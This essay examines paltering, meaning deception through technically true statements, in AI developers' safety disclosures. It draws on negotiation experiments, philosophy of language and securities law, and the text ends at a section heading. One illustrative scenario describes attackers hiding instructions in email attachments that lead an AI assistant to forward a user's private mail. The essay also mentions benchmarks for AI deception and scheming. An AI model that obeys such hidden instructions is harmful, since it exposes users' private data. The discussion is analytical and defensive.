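# Paltering and technically true deception in corporate safety disclosures

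## What paltering is and where AI developers report on safety

Paltering is the use of true statements to give someone a false impression. In one experiment in *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016), participants play the owner of a used car that twice in the past year would not start and both times needed a mechanic. A buyer emails to ask whether the car has ever had problems. One possible reply is that it drives very smoothly, is very responsive, and started without trouble last week at minus five degrees Fahrenheit. All of that is true, but the buyer will probably conclude that the car has always started.

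A company can palter when it reports on the safety of its own products. Securities lawyers and accounting researchers have worried about this in company reports for decades. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now publish a great deal about safety, much of it about tests they designed, ran and interpreted themselves.

### Lies, palters, half-truths and silence

Rogers and colleagues distinguish three ways to deceive. In a lie of commission, the speaker says something they believe is false, as when a seller who knows a car has had problems says it never has. In a lie of omission, the speaker stays silent about a relevant fact so that a false belief forms or persists, as when the buyer remarks that the car seems to work perfectly and the seller doesn't correct them. In paltering, the speaker misleads by saying only true things. Paltering can create a false belief even in reply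 to a direct question, whereas omission works only if the listener already has the false belief or fails to ask the right question.

Philosophers tend to define these terms more narrowly. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a "lie of omission" is not a lie because it involves no statement, and a palter is not a lie because the speaker believes what she says. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, divide a full lie into three elements: an intent to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up with a wrong belief. Their successful palter lacks only the false words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to making success part of the definition, since a palter that fools nobody is still a palter. This objection has some practical importance for published documents, because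 a critic can seldom show what their readers came to believe.

Half-truths have a legal definition, which the U.S. Supreme Court used in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). An investor sued a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. The company's public offering documents had left out a coming international cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, and its shares fell 41% when it announced a drop in its storage business. The Court held that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule, but can sue over half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

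Suppose a developer tests whether its new model will help someone make a poison. Toxicologists make 500 requests once each, and the model refuses them all. When they rephrase each request up to ten times, it complies with 60 of them. It still refuses more often than any model the developer has sold before. A hospital considering buying the model wants to know whether a determined user could get it to help make a poison.

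| What the developer does | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: "No. It refused however hard we pressed." | Lie of commission | The claim is false and the developer knows it |
| Answers: "Toxicologists ran our tests, and it refuses more often than any model we have sold." | Palter | Both claims are true, neither answers the question, and the developer wants the hospital to hear a "no" |
| Answers: "We put 500 such requests to it and it refused every one." | Half-truth | True of the first round, with the 60 failures left out |
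| Hears the hospital say "I assume nobody can talk it round", and turns to the price | Lie of omission | The developer leaves a belief standing that it knows to be wrong |

The categories overlap. If whoever wrote the third answer knew about the 60 failures and left them out so that the hospital would stop asking, the half-truth is also paltering. If the writer had seen only the first round of results, it isn't paltering, though it misleads the hospital just as badly.

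### What developers publish

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards; some companies call it a model card or model report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages and covers coding benchmarks, child safety, biological weapons and the model's capacity for sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published as a website, has separate pages on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), health, hallucinations and the deception of users. Google divides its reporting between a model card and a separate safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents on his blog as thezvi, counted 14 pages in that model's card and 217 in its safety report.

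The developer writes the card and runs most of the tests. Anthropic says it ran every evaluation in the Opus 4.6 card in-house except where the card names an outside tester, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's teams wrote up the findings on the most dangerous capabilities, another internal team criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided which safety standard the model required.

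Those standards belong to a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to specific further steps if a model reaches a set level of capability, called a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's capability levels include High and Critical, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical level for cybersecurity.

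In a risk report, a developer argues more broadly about how much danger its systems pose with their safeguards in place. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, from models that act against their makers' intentions) to be low, and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the supporting argument. The public version of that report has redactions.

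Two shorter kinds of document, launch posts and incident reports, matter as much as the longer ones because more people probably see them. A launch post announces a new model on the company's website, usually with a few headline results. An incident report is the developer's account of something that went wrong, such as a security breach or a model that exceeded its instructions during a test. Incident reports can also influence the longer documents. In the card for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic gives recent incident disclosures as a reason for greater uncertainty in one of its assessments.

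These disclosures are meant for everyone, including customers, journalists, regulators, researchers and rival companies, but few people finish a 200-page card. Even thezvi, who does, tells most of his readers they don't need to go into that much detail. Most people therefore learn about a safety finding from an abstract, a launch post or somebody's summary, and never see a qualification on page 185.

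### What outsiders can check

The wording is the easiest thing to check, because anyone can compare one document with another or with its own earlier version. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, for example, first promised sabotage risk reports for "all future models" above a certain capability. After release, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models" and explained that the new wording matched its original commitment in an earlier card. Adding "frontier" narrows the promise, but a critic who quoted the first version without Anthropic's explanation would be telling a half-truth.

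Test scores are harder to check. An outsider can often run a public benchmark on the released model, but may get a different number from the developer's without either of them having done anything wrong. Scores can vary widely with elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and with the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. In one of its automated tests of AI research skills, Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled what Opus 4.6 achieved with the standard one.

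Outsiders cannot independently check some of the evidence behind safety claims. Anthropic tests versions of its models from partway through training, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, and outsiders cannot download these versions. They also cannot repeat the company's judgement calls. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored roughly high enough on benchmark tasks that the scores alone could no longer rule out its having reached a particular AI research threshold. The company still ruled it out, mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future scaffolding, although some thought that powerful enough scaffolding might bring it close. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed all of this, but readers cannot rerun the survey.

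Outside measurements can help readers check a company's safety claims, but they seldom match those claims exactly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 stays below a threshold for AI speeding up the company's own research. He relies on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. He says the estimate refers to a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in capability. The estimate is a serious reason to question Anthropic's finding, but it doesn't test the finding directly.

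### Four questions to ask of a safety statement

Given those limits, a reader who suspects that a developer's statement misleads can still ask:

1. What exactly did the developer say, and when?
2. What would an ordinary reader of that document conclude?
3. What else was true, going by the fuller record of tests, earlier versions and outside findings?
4. What has the developer said in reply?

The most famous palter is a good test case, partly because it is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. On 21 January 1998, the broadcaster Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton to confirm that he had had no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. The official transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, *Interview With Jim Lehrer of the PBS "News Hour"* (1998), gives his answer as "There is not a sexual relationship—that is accurate." Lehrer had asked about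 the past, and Clinton answered in the present tense. According to Rogers and colleagues, Lehrer and many viewers inferred that there had never been such a relationship, but it had ended months earlier. In a statement he later read to a grand jury, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1998), Clinton admitted to wrongful conduct in 1996 and 1997 but denied that it amounted to "sexual relations" as he had understood the term in an earlier deposition.

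The documents are enough to show that Clinton's answer to Lehrer misled people. Rogers and colleagues go further and say that he intended it to mislead, through his careful use of "is". He may well have. But on the same day he also told two reporters from the newspaper Roll Call that "The relationship was not sexual", according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Excerpt of a Telephone Interview With Morton Kondracke and Ed Henry* (1998). That statement is in the past tense, so the wording of "is" can't make it technically true. Either it was a plain falsehood, or Clinton was relying on a narrow meaning of "sexual" all along and the tense was incidental. A reader can't be sure which of these was in his mind.

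### Misleading effect and intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers reserve "deceive" for intentional acts and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs either on purpose or by accident. Paltering is deception in this sense. Schauer and Zeckhauser treat it as an intentional act, and Todd Rogers, in the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth*, defines it by what the speaker "knowingly" does. Saying that a developer paltered, rather than that its statement was misleading, therefore makes a claim about somebody's state of mind.

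The four questions concern the second kind of claim. They compare words, facts and a reasonable reader's conclusion, and American consumer law does much the same. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy, as the Federal Register (2016) summarises it, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect what they do. The Commission looks at the "net impression" of an advertisement. The test does not depend on what the advertiser was thinking, so the law's "deceptive" is closer to the philosophers' "misleading".

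Proving intent takes other evidence, such as a draft that still includes the bad result, an email explaining why it was removed, or testimony about who knew what. Outsiders rarely have any of this. A company is also made up of many people, and the person who writes the summary of a long card may never have seen the result that would have changed it. Haste or a paragraph copied from the previous card can cause the same omission as a decision to hide something. For example, thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and another on others "to ensure Argon always wins the comparison". Any reader of the report can check whether the comparisons shift, but the motive is his inference. He may be right, since a run of choices that all favor the same product is some evidence of purpose. It isn't proof, though, when the critic has picked the examples.

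Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that paltering is common precisely because it is so hard to prove: a palterer who gets caught can always say that people misunderstood. A critic this cautious, who never alleges intent without evidence such as a leaked email, will therefore fail to accuse some real palterers. But a customer deciding whether to rely on a safety claim mostly needs to know whether it is misleading, and a developer can correct a misleading sentence without knowing why an employee wrote it.

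## How a true statement produces a false belief

### From words to belief

In an example from Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a driver standing beside a stalled car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." Taken literally, the reply only gives the location of a garage. But the driver will also conclude that the garage has petrol to sell and is open, or at least may be. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a listener reasonably takes a speaker to mean beyond the literal words.

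Implicatures depend on an assumption that the speaker is cooperating. Grice's cooperative principle is that people should make what they say suit the purpose of the conversation, and he divided it into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and (he was less sure of this part) no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
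- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

The driver probably reasons as follows without noticing. The passer-by has mentioned a garage, and the driver has no reason to doubt that he is trying to help. A closed garage would be no help, so the passer-by must think this one may be open. The passer-by can see that the driver will draw that conclusion, and he has done nothing to prevent it. Now suppose the passer-by knows that the garage shut an hour ago. His statement is still true and the driver's reasoning is still sensible, but the driver walks round the corner to a closed garage.

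People can also break a maxim openly, without misleading anyone. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a would-be philosopher mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher expects the reader to notice what is missing and conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy. A speaker misleads by breaking a maxim quietly, so that the listener still assumes the speaker is cooperating. The same omission from a safety report can warn an expert who knows which test should be there and mislead a newcomer who has never heard of the test and assumes the report is complete.

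Speakers can cancel an implicature, often with only a few words. "There is a garage round the corner, but I think it's shut" would have saved the driver the walk. Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out a short clause that would have prevented a false belief.

Grice was writing about conversation, and a company's public report isn't one. Readers discount some of what a company tells them because they know it has something to sell. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that a restaurant that calls its own pastrami sandwich "famous" fools almost nobody. But a developer publishes a system card to inform people about risks, so its readers have much better grounds for assuming cooperation than readers of a menu do.

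### Five routes to a false belief

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant that reads and answers email. Attackers can hide instructions in a message, such as an order to forward the user's private correspondence. Before launch, an outside security firm tries this 1,000 times. The assistant ignores all 500 instructions hidden in the text of an email but obeys 100 of the 500 hidden in attachments. The developer launches it anyway and fixes the attachment problem two months later.

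At launch, a journalist asks whether a malicious email could make the assistant leak private messages. The developer replies that an outside firm spent six weeks attacking it. The reply is true, but it only answers whether anyone had tested the product. The journalist assumes the reply is relevant to her question, and it would be reassuring only if the attacks had failed, so she concludes that they did.

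The developer could instead present some of its true results as if they were all of them: "The assistant ignored all 500 malicious instructions placed in the text of an email." The false belief comes from the maxim of quantity, because readers expect a company that reports its test results to mention a much worse result. The words "in the text of an email" limit the claim, but they only help a reader who already knows that attachments can also carry malicious instructions.

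After the repair, the developer writes that the assistant "does not obey instructions hidden in attachments", which is now true. A customer who has used the product since launch wants to know whether her messages leaked, and she will probably take the statement to cover the past two months as well. Clinton's use of the present tense "is" in his interview with Jim Lehrer misled viewers in the same way. A statement can also mislead through its scope. "No paying customer has reported a leak" may be true because nearly everyone uses the free version.

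A true comparison can mislead when the baseline is weak. Suppose a developer's new assistant obeys hidden instructions in 100 of 500 attachments, while its previous assistant obeyed them in 250 and a typical competitor's obeys them in 10. The developer can truthfully announce that the new product obeys hidden instructions less than half as often as the old one. Readers assume that the developer chose a sensible baseline and conclude that the product is fairly secure, even though it fails ten times as often as the competitor's.

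Finally, the developer could announce that the firm found "no critical vulnerabilities", when its engineers reserve "critical" for flaws that would let an attacker take over the company's own servers. Most readers will think nothing was seriously wrong. They have misunderstood the literal content, so their error comes before any implicature, unlike in the other four cases. A specialist may understand the same sentence correctly. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, could likewise truthfully tell people that he and his partner "got to the finals" of the World Pairs Championship. Anyone who pictures a tennis final will imagine two pairs, but 10 percent of the pairs reached the finals of that event.

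A fact-checker who looked only at the words would pass all five statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in tests of AI systems' output. All 50 benchmarks it surveys test for fabricated content, but only three touch on technically true statements that mislead. These are harder to test for because the tester has to judge what a reader would infer. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) makes the same distinction in economic theory, where identifying a lie requires only the accepted meanings of the words, while identifying a deception requires a model of how the audience interprets them. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) assigns separate costs to lying and deception.

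Whether a statement is "technically true" can be open to argument, because many sentences are incomplete without their context. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Jennifer Saul's 2012 book of that name, describes one of her examples. A nurse holds up a bottle of heart medicine and asks whether a patient called Dave has had enough. A colleague who wants Dave to die answers, "Dave's had enough," without specifying what Dave has had enough of. Saul counts context as part of what a speaker says if the sentence could not be true or false without it. The colleague has therefore lied if he believes that every acceptable way of completing his sentence is false.

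Many sentences in safety documents leave part of the claim unstated, as when a developer calls its safeguards "sufficient" without saying what they are sufficient for. If the developer believes they are inadequate for every purpose a reader could reasonably have in mind, the statement looks like a lie on Saul's account. The reviewer objects that Saul hasn't settled which ways of completing such a claim are acceptable, and a developer with a private standard of sufficiency could exploit that.

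### Why paltering may do more harm than lying

Schauer and Zeckhauser think people are too easy on palterers. One of them makes furniture, and his friends know it. When a friend admires the workmanship of a shop-bought desk in his office and he says "thank you", the friend believes he built it. He could have lied with the same intention and left the friend with the same belief. That palter is trivial, but in a serious matter the victim of a palter can lose as much as the victim of a lie.

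They also argue that palters may do more total harm than lies. A palter is harder to prove than a lie and attracts less blame if it is discovered. There are also many ways to palter about a given fact, but perhaps only one or two ways to lie about it. The argument is plausible, though they call it a conjecture and admit that a tally would be difficult to prepare.

A simple calculation shows how paltering damages trust. Suppose five of 100 messages are palters. Someone who believes everything makes five mistakes. Someone who rejects anything suspicious catches all five palters but, in this example, also rejects a tenth of the 95 honest messages, making 9.5 mistakes on average. If ten of the messages are palters, believing everything produces ten mistakes and suspicion produces nine. Suspicion now leads to fewer mistakes, which harms honest speakers because people stop believing them.

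The comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, which is rarely true in matters of safety. Even with only five palters in 100, suspicion is the better policy if believing a palter does more than 1.9 times as much harm as doubting an honest message (9.5 divided by 5). That could easily be true for a hospital choosing an AI system. A developer that reports its bad results in full then suffers for its competitors' palters, because the hospital can't tell which reports are complete.

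Schauer and Zeckhauser don't want to ruin anyone over a single palter, partly because it is easy to accuse an honest person by mistake. They prefer small penalties to reputation that grow with repetition, as parking fines do in some places. But they argued in a 2007 working paper that the sanctions for a palter proven harmful should be at least as stiff as those for lying.

### Is misleading any better than lying?

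Many people, including many philosophers, think that misleading is less wrong than lying. One traditional argument is that rational adults are responsible for the conclusions they draw from what they hear. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jonathan Adler reads Immanuel Kant as making this argument and limiting a speaker's duties to what he says. On this view, someone who misleads is only partly responsible for the false belief, while a liar is fully responsible.

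Saul replies with two muggings. One victim keeps to safe streets, and the other wanders through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The second victim did more to bring the crime about, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer finds the analogy imperfect, since a misled listener has to form the false belief himself, whereas a mugging victim needn't do anything. That is a real difference, but I doubt—

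as Webber (2013) does in *Liar!*—that it excuses the speaker. Webber points out that conversation only works if people assume cooperation, so drawing the implied conclusion isn't really optional. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, adds a practical objection: if speakers answer only for their explicit words, it becomes practically impossible to hold them responsible at all.

The traditional argument is weaker still when a company addresses the public. The company can predict the inference that thousands of people will make from the same sentence, but those people can't check it. A professional buyer who reads about the 500 instructions in email text and never asks about attachments may have been careless. That might affect who should bear the buyer's losses, but it doesn't make the developer's statement more honest.

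Webber has a better reason for condemning lies more strongly than misleading statements. He distinguishes the credibility of a speaker's assertions from the credibility of the speaker's implications. In a television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times, and Howard never gave a straight answer. Viewers learned not to trust his implications, but his refusal to say "no" arguably made his assertions more credible. People can still get information from a misleading speaker if they ask a direct question, but they can't use a liar as a source at all.

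Readers of a launch post can't question the developer as Paxman questioned Howard, and most don't suspect there is anything to ask. A journalist or a large customer may get to ask, but a developer can ignore an email with much less embarrassment than Howard suffered on television. Part of Webber's argument still holds. If a developer never publishes a literal falsehood, a specialist can go through its system card word by word and rely on exactly what it asserts, although this does little for people who read only the summary.

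Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, argues against the traditional view that misleading is generally better than lying, and concludes that it is generally worse. A liar relies on the listener to accept what he asserts, while someone who misleads also relies on her to work out what he implies, and so exploits a greater trust. How far this applies to a company depends on how much trust it has invited. Few people place much trust in an advertisement, but a developer that publishes 200 pages of test results invites much more, and the readers who try hardest to understand what it means are the easiest to mislead.

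Saul argues that, other things being equal, neither lying nor misleading is morally better. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she concludes that someone who feels a need to deceive might usually as well lie. She thinks misleading seems better because people confuse judgements of the act with those of the person who does it. She allows that misleading may be preferable in special contexts, and Times Higher Education's review of her book gives the witness box as an example. There, a lawyer's job is to ask follow-up questions. Readers of a safety report have no such help, so a company that misleads the public has little claim to a similar exception, and Saul's view seems the most convincing of the four here.

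All four positions concern deliberate deception, but a company can also mislead through carelessness. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) imagines a public health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling. He knows that tests are scarce but doesn't consider that many of his listeners don't know this. Saul calls this negligent misleading, and she expects more care from experts than from the public. She treats the case differently if the official explains the shortage and somebody else edits the explanation out. By the same reasoning, a developer may be blameless when a newspaper drops a caveat that was in the developer's system card, but not when the developer leaves it out of its own launch post.

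## Why people palter instead of lying, and what happens when they are caught

Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying, but people who want to deceive someone often behave as if it is. Rogers and colleagues tested this in two pilot studies and six experiments, nearly all of them about negotiation. Their 2014 working paper numbered the studies differently and included four experiments that the published paper omits.

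In the first published pilot study, 100 people read definitions of paltering, lying by commission and lying by omission, then sorted nine examples into those categories. On average they recognised 2.6 of the three palters, about the same as for the other two categories. Ordinary people can evidently tell a palter from a lie once they have read definitions of both.

### How often negotiators palter

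In the second pilot study, the researchers asked 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how they negotiated. About half (52%) said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 57% said they lied by omission that often, but only 21% said the same of lying by commission. About a third (32%) thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied by commission. Most (88%) said they paltered to get a better deal.

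In the working paper's survey of 65 executives, 80% considered their palters honest. The wording may explain much of the difference from the later survey, because it is harder to call yourself honest after agreeing that you misled somebody. The earlier question was about what people thought "when you do palter". People in the later survey were asked about times when they had misled someone by paltering, and they also answered the same question about lies.

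Both surveys depend on what people will admit to. It also matters who handled the data, because Harvard found that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Her four co-authors report who collected the data for the paltering studies on a web page, Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*. Norton, Rogers and Schweitzer say that Gino helped only with the survey of 184 managers, while Zeckhauser says he doesn't know whether she helped with that survey or any of the other studies. Rogers has posted the survey's raw data online, so other researchers can at least reanalyse them.

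This is a reason to put more weight on the experiments than on the survey's 52% figure, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the survey. The web page covers only the published studies, so it doesn't show who collected the data for the survey of 65 executives or for the working paper's extra experiments.

### Turning down the more profitable lie

In the used-car experiment, Rogers and colleagues let one group choose between admitting that the car had twice failed to start and paltering about how smoothly it drives. Another group chose between the honest answer and a lie, "This car has never had problems." All 550 participants would earn a dollar if the car sold. The truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale, the palter 60% and the lie 80%. Although the lie offered the best chance of a sale, only 55% of those who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter.

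The working paper describes two earlier runs. When the palter and the lie were equally profitable, 73% of people offered the palter used it, and 56% of those offered the lie told it (261 participants). When the lie gave a 90% chance of a sale and the palter 60%, the figures were 61% and 48% (319 participants). People offered the palter faced the same choice in both runs, so the fall from 73% to 61% gives some idea of how much these percentages vary between samples. The gap between paltering and lying varied less, from 13 to 17 percentage points across all three runs.

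Nobody in these experiments had to choose directly between a palter and a lie. The results show that some people will mislead others with a true statement but would tell the truth if their only other option were to lie, so a rule against false statements won't stop them from misleading.

Rogers and colleagues think people who palter want the money but also want to think well of themselves. On a seven-point scale of how ethical each was, participants rated the palter 4.05 and the lie 2.12. Once the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the difference in how often people misled was no longer statistically significant. That fits the explanation, but participants gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. The study was also a weak test of conscience, since there was no real buyer to cheat and a random number generator decided whether the car sold.

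A negotiator with something to hide can also answer a question with another question. Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017), in *The Economic and Interpersonal Consequences of Deflecting Direct Questions*, found across four experiments that this can do the negotiator less harm than honesty, deception or openly refusing to answer. They think it works because people feel they ought to answer a direct question, even from someone who has just avoided theirs. The tactic is little help in a written report.

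### What the palterer gains

Rogers and colleagues tested how much a negotiator gains by paltering. They asked 80 students to play a landowner and negotiate face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, but not that it now had commercial plans. When they asked about the firm's plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

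The palter worked almost as well as the lie. Of the students who heard the truth, 92% believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price students would accept for the land averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between the palter and the lie could easily be due to chance. Before they learned the facts, the students trusted all three groups of buyers about equally.

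One of the researchers had coached those buyers, and amateurs did less well. In an online version of the negotiation with 98 pairs of participants, among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made 16% more profit than buyers told to be honest. But 15% of the palter group's negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% in the honest group. With those failures included, the two groups earned almost the same on average ($10.6 million and $10.5 million in the game's money).

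The higher risk of failure is uncertain, because only eight negotiations failed. The difference in risk was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared buyers by what they had actually said instead of by their instructions. A fifth of the buyers in the honest group, who were instructed to answer directly, paltered anyway.

In the working paper, Rogers and colleagues also tried giving people more time and a 50-cent bonus for reaching any deal. All but one of 156 pairs then agreed, and the palter group earned 24% more than the honest group. This comparison is also flawed, because 19% of buyers in the palter group and 25% in the honest group lied outright. Still, paltering plausibly pays best when the other side badly wants a deal and won't walk away over an evasive answer.

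### How people judge an exposed palter

After the face-to-face negotiations, the researchers told the students what the buyers had planned. Trust fell by 1.85 points for palterers and 2.24 points for liars on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, 155 people imagined asking a buyer about his plans, hearing a true, paltering or false answer, and later discovering the facts. The table compares their judgements with those of would-be deceivers and outside observers.

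| Who judged | Scale, from 1 to 7 | Palter | Lie | Truth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People offered a chance to mislead | Ethical (higher is better) | 4.05 | 2.12 | Not rated | Rogers and colleagues |
| Students who had negotiated face to face | Honest (higher is better) | 2.98 | 2.32 | 5.99 | Rogers and colleagues |
| People imagining that they were the seller | Unethical (higher is worse) | 4.30 | 4.61 | 3.24 | Rogers and colleagues |
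| Outside observers | Honest (higher is better) | 3.4 | 2.2 | Not tested | Rogers and colleagues, 2014 working paper |

People with a chance to mislead saw a large difference between paltering and lying, but their targets saw a much smaller one. Rogers and colleagues argue that this is because palterers think about their statements, which were true, while targets think about the false impression they were left with, which a lie would also have created.

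The explanation is plausible, although the experiments measured how people judged paltering, not what they were thinking about. In one, 130 people imagined selling a car by paltering and rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7, while 128 people imagined buying it and rated the seller's at 2.49. Even the palterers didn't think they had behaved especially well. The gap was wider in the online land negotiation, where buyers in the palter group rated their own honesty at 5.0 and the sellers rated it at 2.8. But buyers in the honest group also rated themselves higher than the sellers did, at 6.1 against 4.6, so much of the disagreement may come from people generally judging themselves kindly. Paltering seemed to widen the gap, but that result was only marginally significant.

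Rogers and colleagues conclude that targets judge a palter as harshly as a lie, but "almost as harshly" would be safer. In the imagined negotiation, the liar's answer scored 0.31 points worse than the palterer's. The study had so few participants that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost a full point worse for the liar to about a third of a point better.

Outside observers judged the palterer less harshly. In the working paper, 385 people read a transcript of somebody else's negotiation, learned the buyer's real plans and rated his honesty. The researchers infer that a palter looks worse to its target than to a bystander. They may be right, but this palter was also less convincing than the lie. Among the observers who had prepared to play the seller, and so didn't yet know the buyer's plans, 53% guessed them correctly after reading the palter and only 26% after reading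 the lie. People may judge a deception less harshly when they have seen through it.

People judge their own paltering more harshly when it answers a direct question. In the last published experiment, 255 people imagined selling a car and paltering about its engine to a buyer who assumed that it had problems. They rated their own ethics at 2.74 if the buyer also asked whether this was correct, compared with 3.41 if he didn't. They also felt more obliged to say something about the engine when asked. The paper's abstract describes these as the judgements of targets, but every participant played the seller, so the ratings are little evidence of how angry a buyer would be.

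### When the audience forgets the question

A used-car buyer knows what she asked, but an audience listening to someone else's question may soon forget it. Rogers and Norton studied such audiences in *The Artful Dodger* (2011). They showed 333 people a mock political debate in which a speaker gave an answer about health care. Some viewers heard the moderator ask about health care, while others heard a question about illegal drugs. Afterwards, viewers picked the question from a list of four. When the answer fitted the question, 85% chose correctly, but only 45% did when the speaker had dodged the question about drugs.

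Viewers caught more dodges when they were looking for them. Among those who saw the dodge, 69% of those told to watch whether the speakers answered remembered the question, compared with 39% of those with no goal and 25% of those who were thinking about whether they liked the speakers. In a later experiment, keeping the question on the screen raised the share who remembered it from 39% to 88%.

A clumsy dodge is easier to spot. When the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker gave the same answer about health care, 70% of listeners remembered the question, and listeners rated him lower than those who heard him asked about drugs or health care did. Dodging the drugs question did not detectably lower his ratings. Listeners rated him higher when he dodged it fluently than when he answered the health-care question with a lot of "um"s and pauses (3.24 against 2.78 on a six-point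 scale).

A dodge isn't always a palter, since it may leave the audience with no belief about drugs policy. But a palter given in reply to a question often depends, as a dodge does, on the listener losing track of what was asked. Someone who has forgotten that the question was "has this car ever had problems?" won't notice that the reply was about last week.

Later research suggests that audiences aren't always so forgiving. Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes experiments in which David Clementson showed videos of an invented politician to 200 students and 200 older Americans. Both groups trusted the politician less if he changed the subject or said "no comment". Clementson's changes of subject may have been easier to notice than Rogers and Norton's, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. People also see dodges that aren't there. According to Scientific American, Clementson counted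 51 accusations of question-dodging in American presidential debates, and the accused candidate had gone off-topic in only about a third of the cases.

Reading an answer probably makes it easier to tell which question it fits. When 48 people read the health-care answer on its own, 94% picked the question it fitted. But a reader of a developer's launch post often has to supply the question herself. If she only wants to know generally whether a model is safe, almost any reassuring fact will seem like an answer.

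### From paid negotiators to companies

The experiments probably understate how attractive paltering is to a company. Rogers and colleagues chose the palters and the situations themselves, but they point out that people in real life can wait for a situation in which a palter will work and probably go undiscovered. People may also palter when a lie would have legal consequences. That applies to companies, although American securities law also covers some half-truths.

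The penalties, however, are probably less certain outside the laboratory. The researchers always revealed the deception, and in one experiment they told the buyers that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts. A developer's customers may never learn the facts, or may hear them from a critic whose account the developer disputes. Many people who read about such a dispute will not have relied on the original statement. If the working paper is right about bystanders, these readers will judge the developer more leniently than a hospital that bought the product because of the statement.

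It is less clear how the psychology of a single negotiator applies to a committee. Suppose one employee runs the tests, another writes the summary, a lawyer checks that each sentence is true and an executive approves the result. Each can truthfully say that their own part was accurate, and perhaps nobody feels responsible for the overall impression. This could make misleading statements more common even if no one involved would palter alone. But a committee also gives more people a chance to object, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger, or how a writer feels about an audience of thousands. Most of what a developer publishes doesn't answer a direct question, so its writers may feel less obliged to mention a bad result than if a customer had asked about it.

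Palterers and their targets probably judge palters differently in safety disclosures too. A developer accused of misleading people may reply that every sentence was accurate and sincerely think this settles the matter. A customer who believed something false because of those sentences will think the developer has missed the point. Rogers and colleagues expect this mismatch to make conflicts worse, because palterers don't foresee how badly their targets will react when they find out. The developer's indignation is therefore poor evidence that its statement was fair, and the customer's anger is poor evidence that anyone meant to deceive her.

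## Why silence should count as bad news: the unraveling argument

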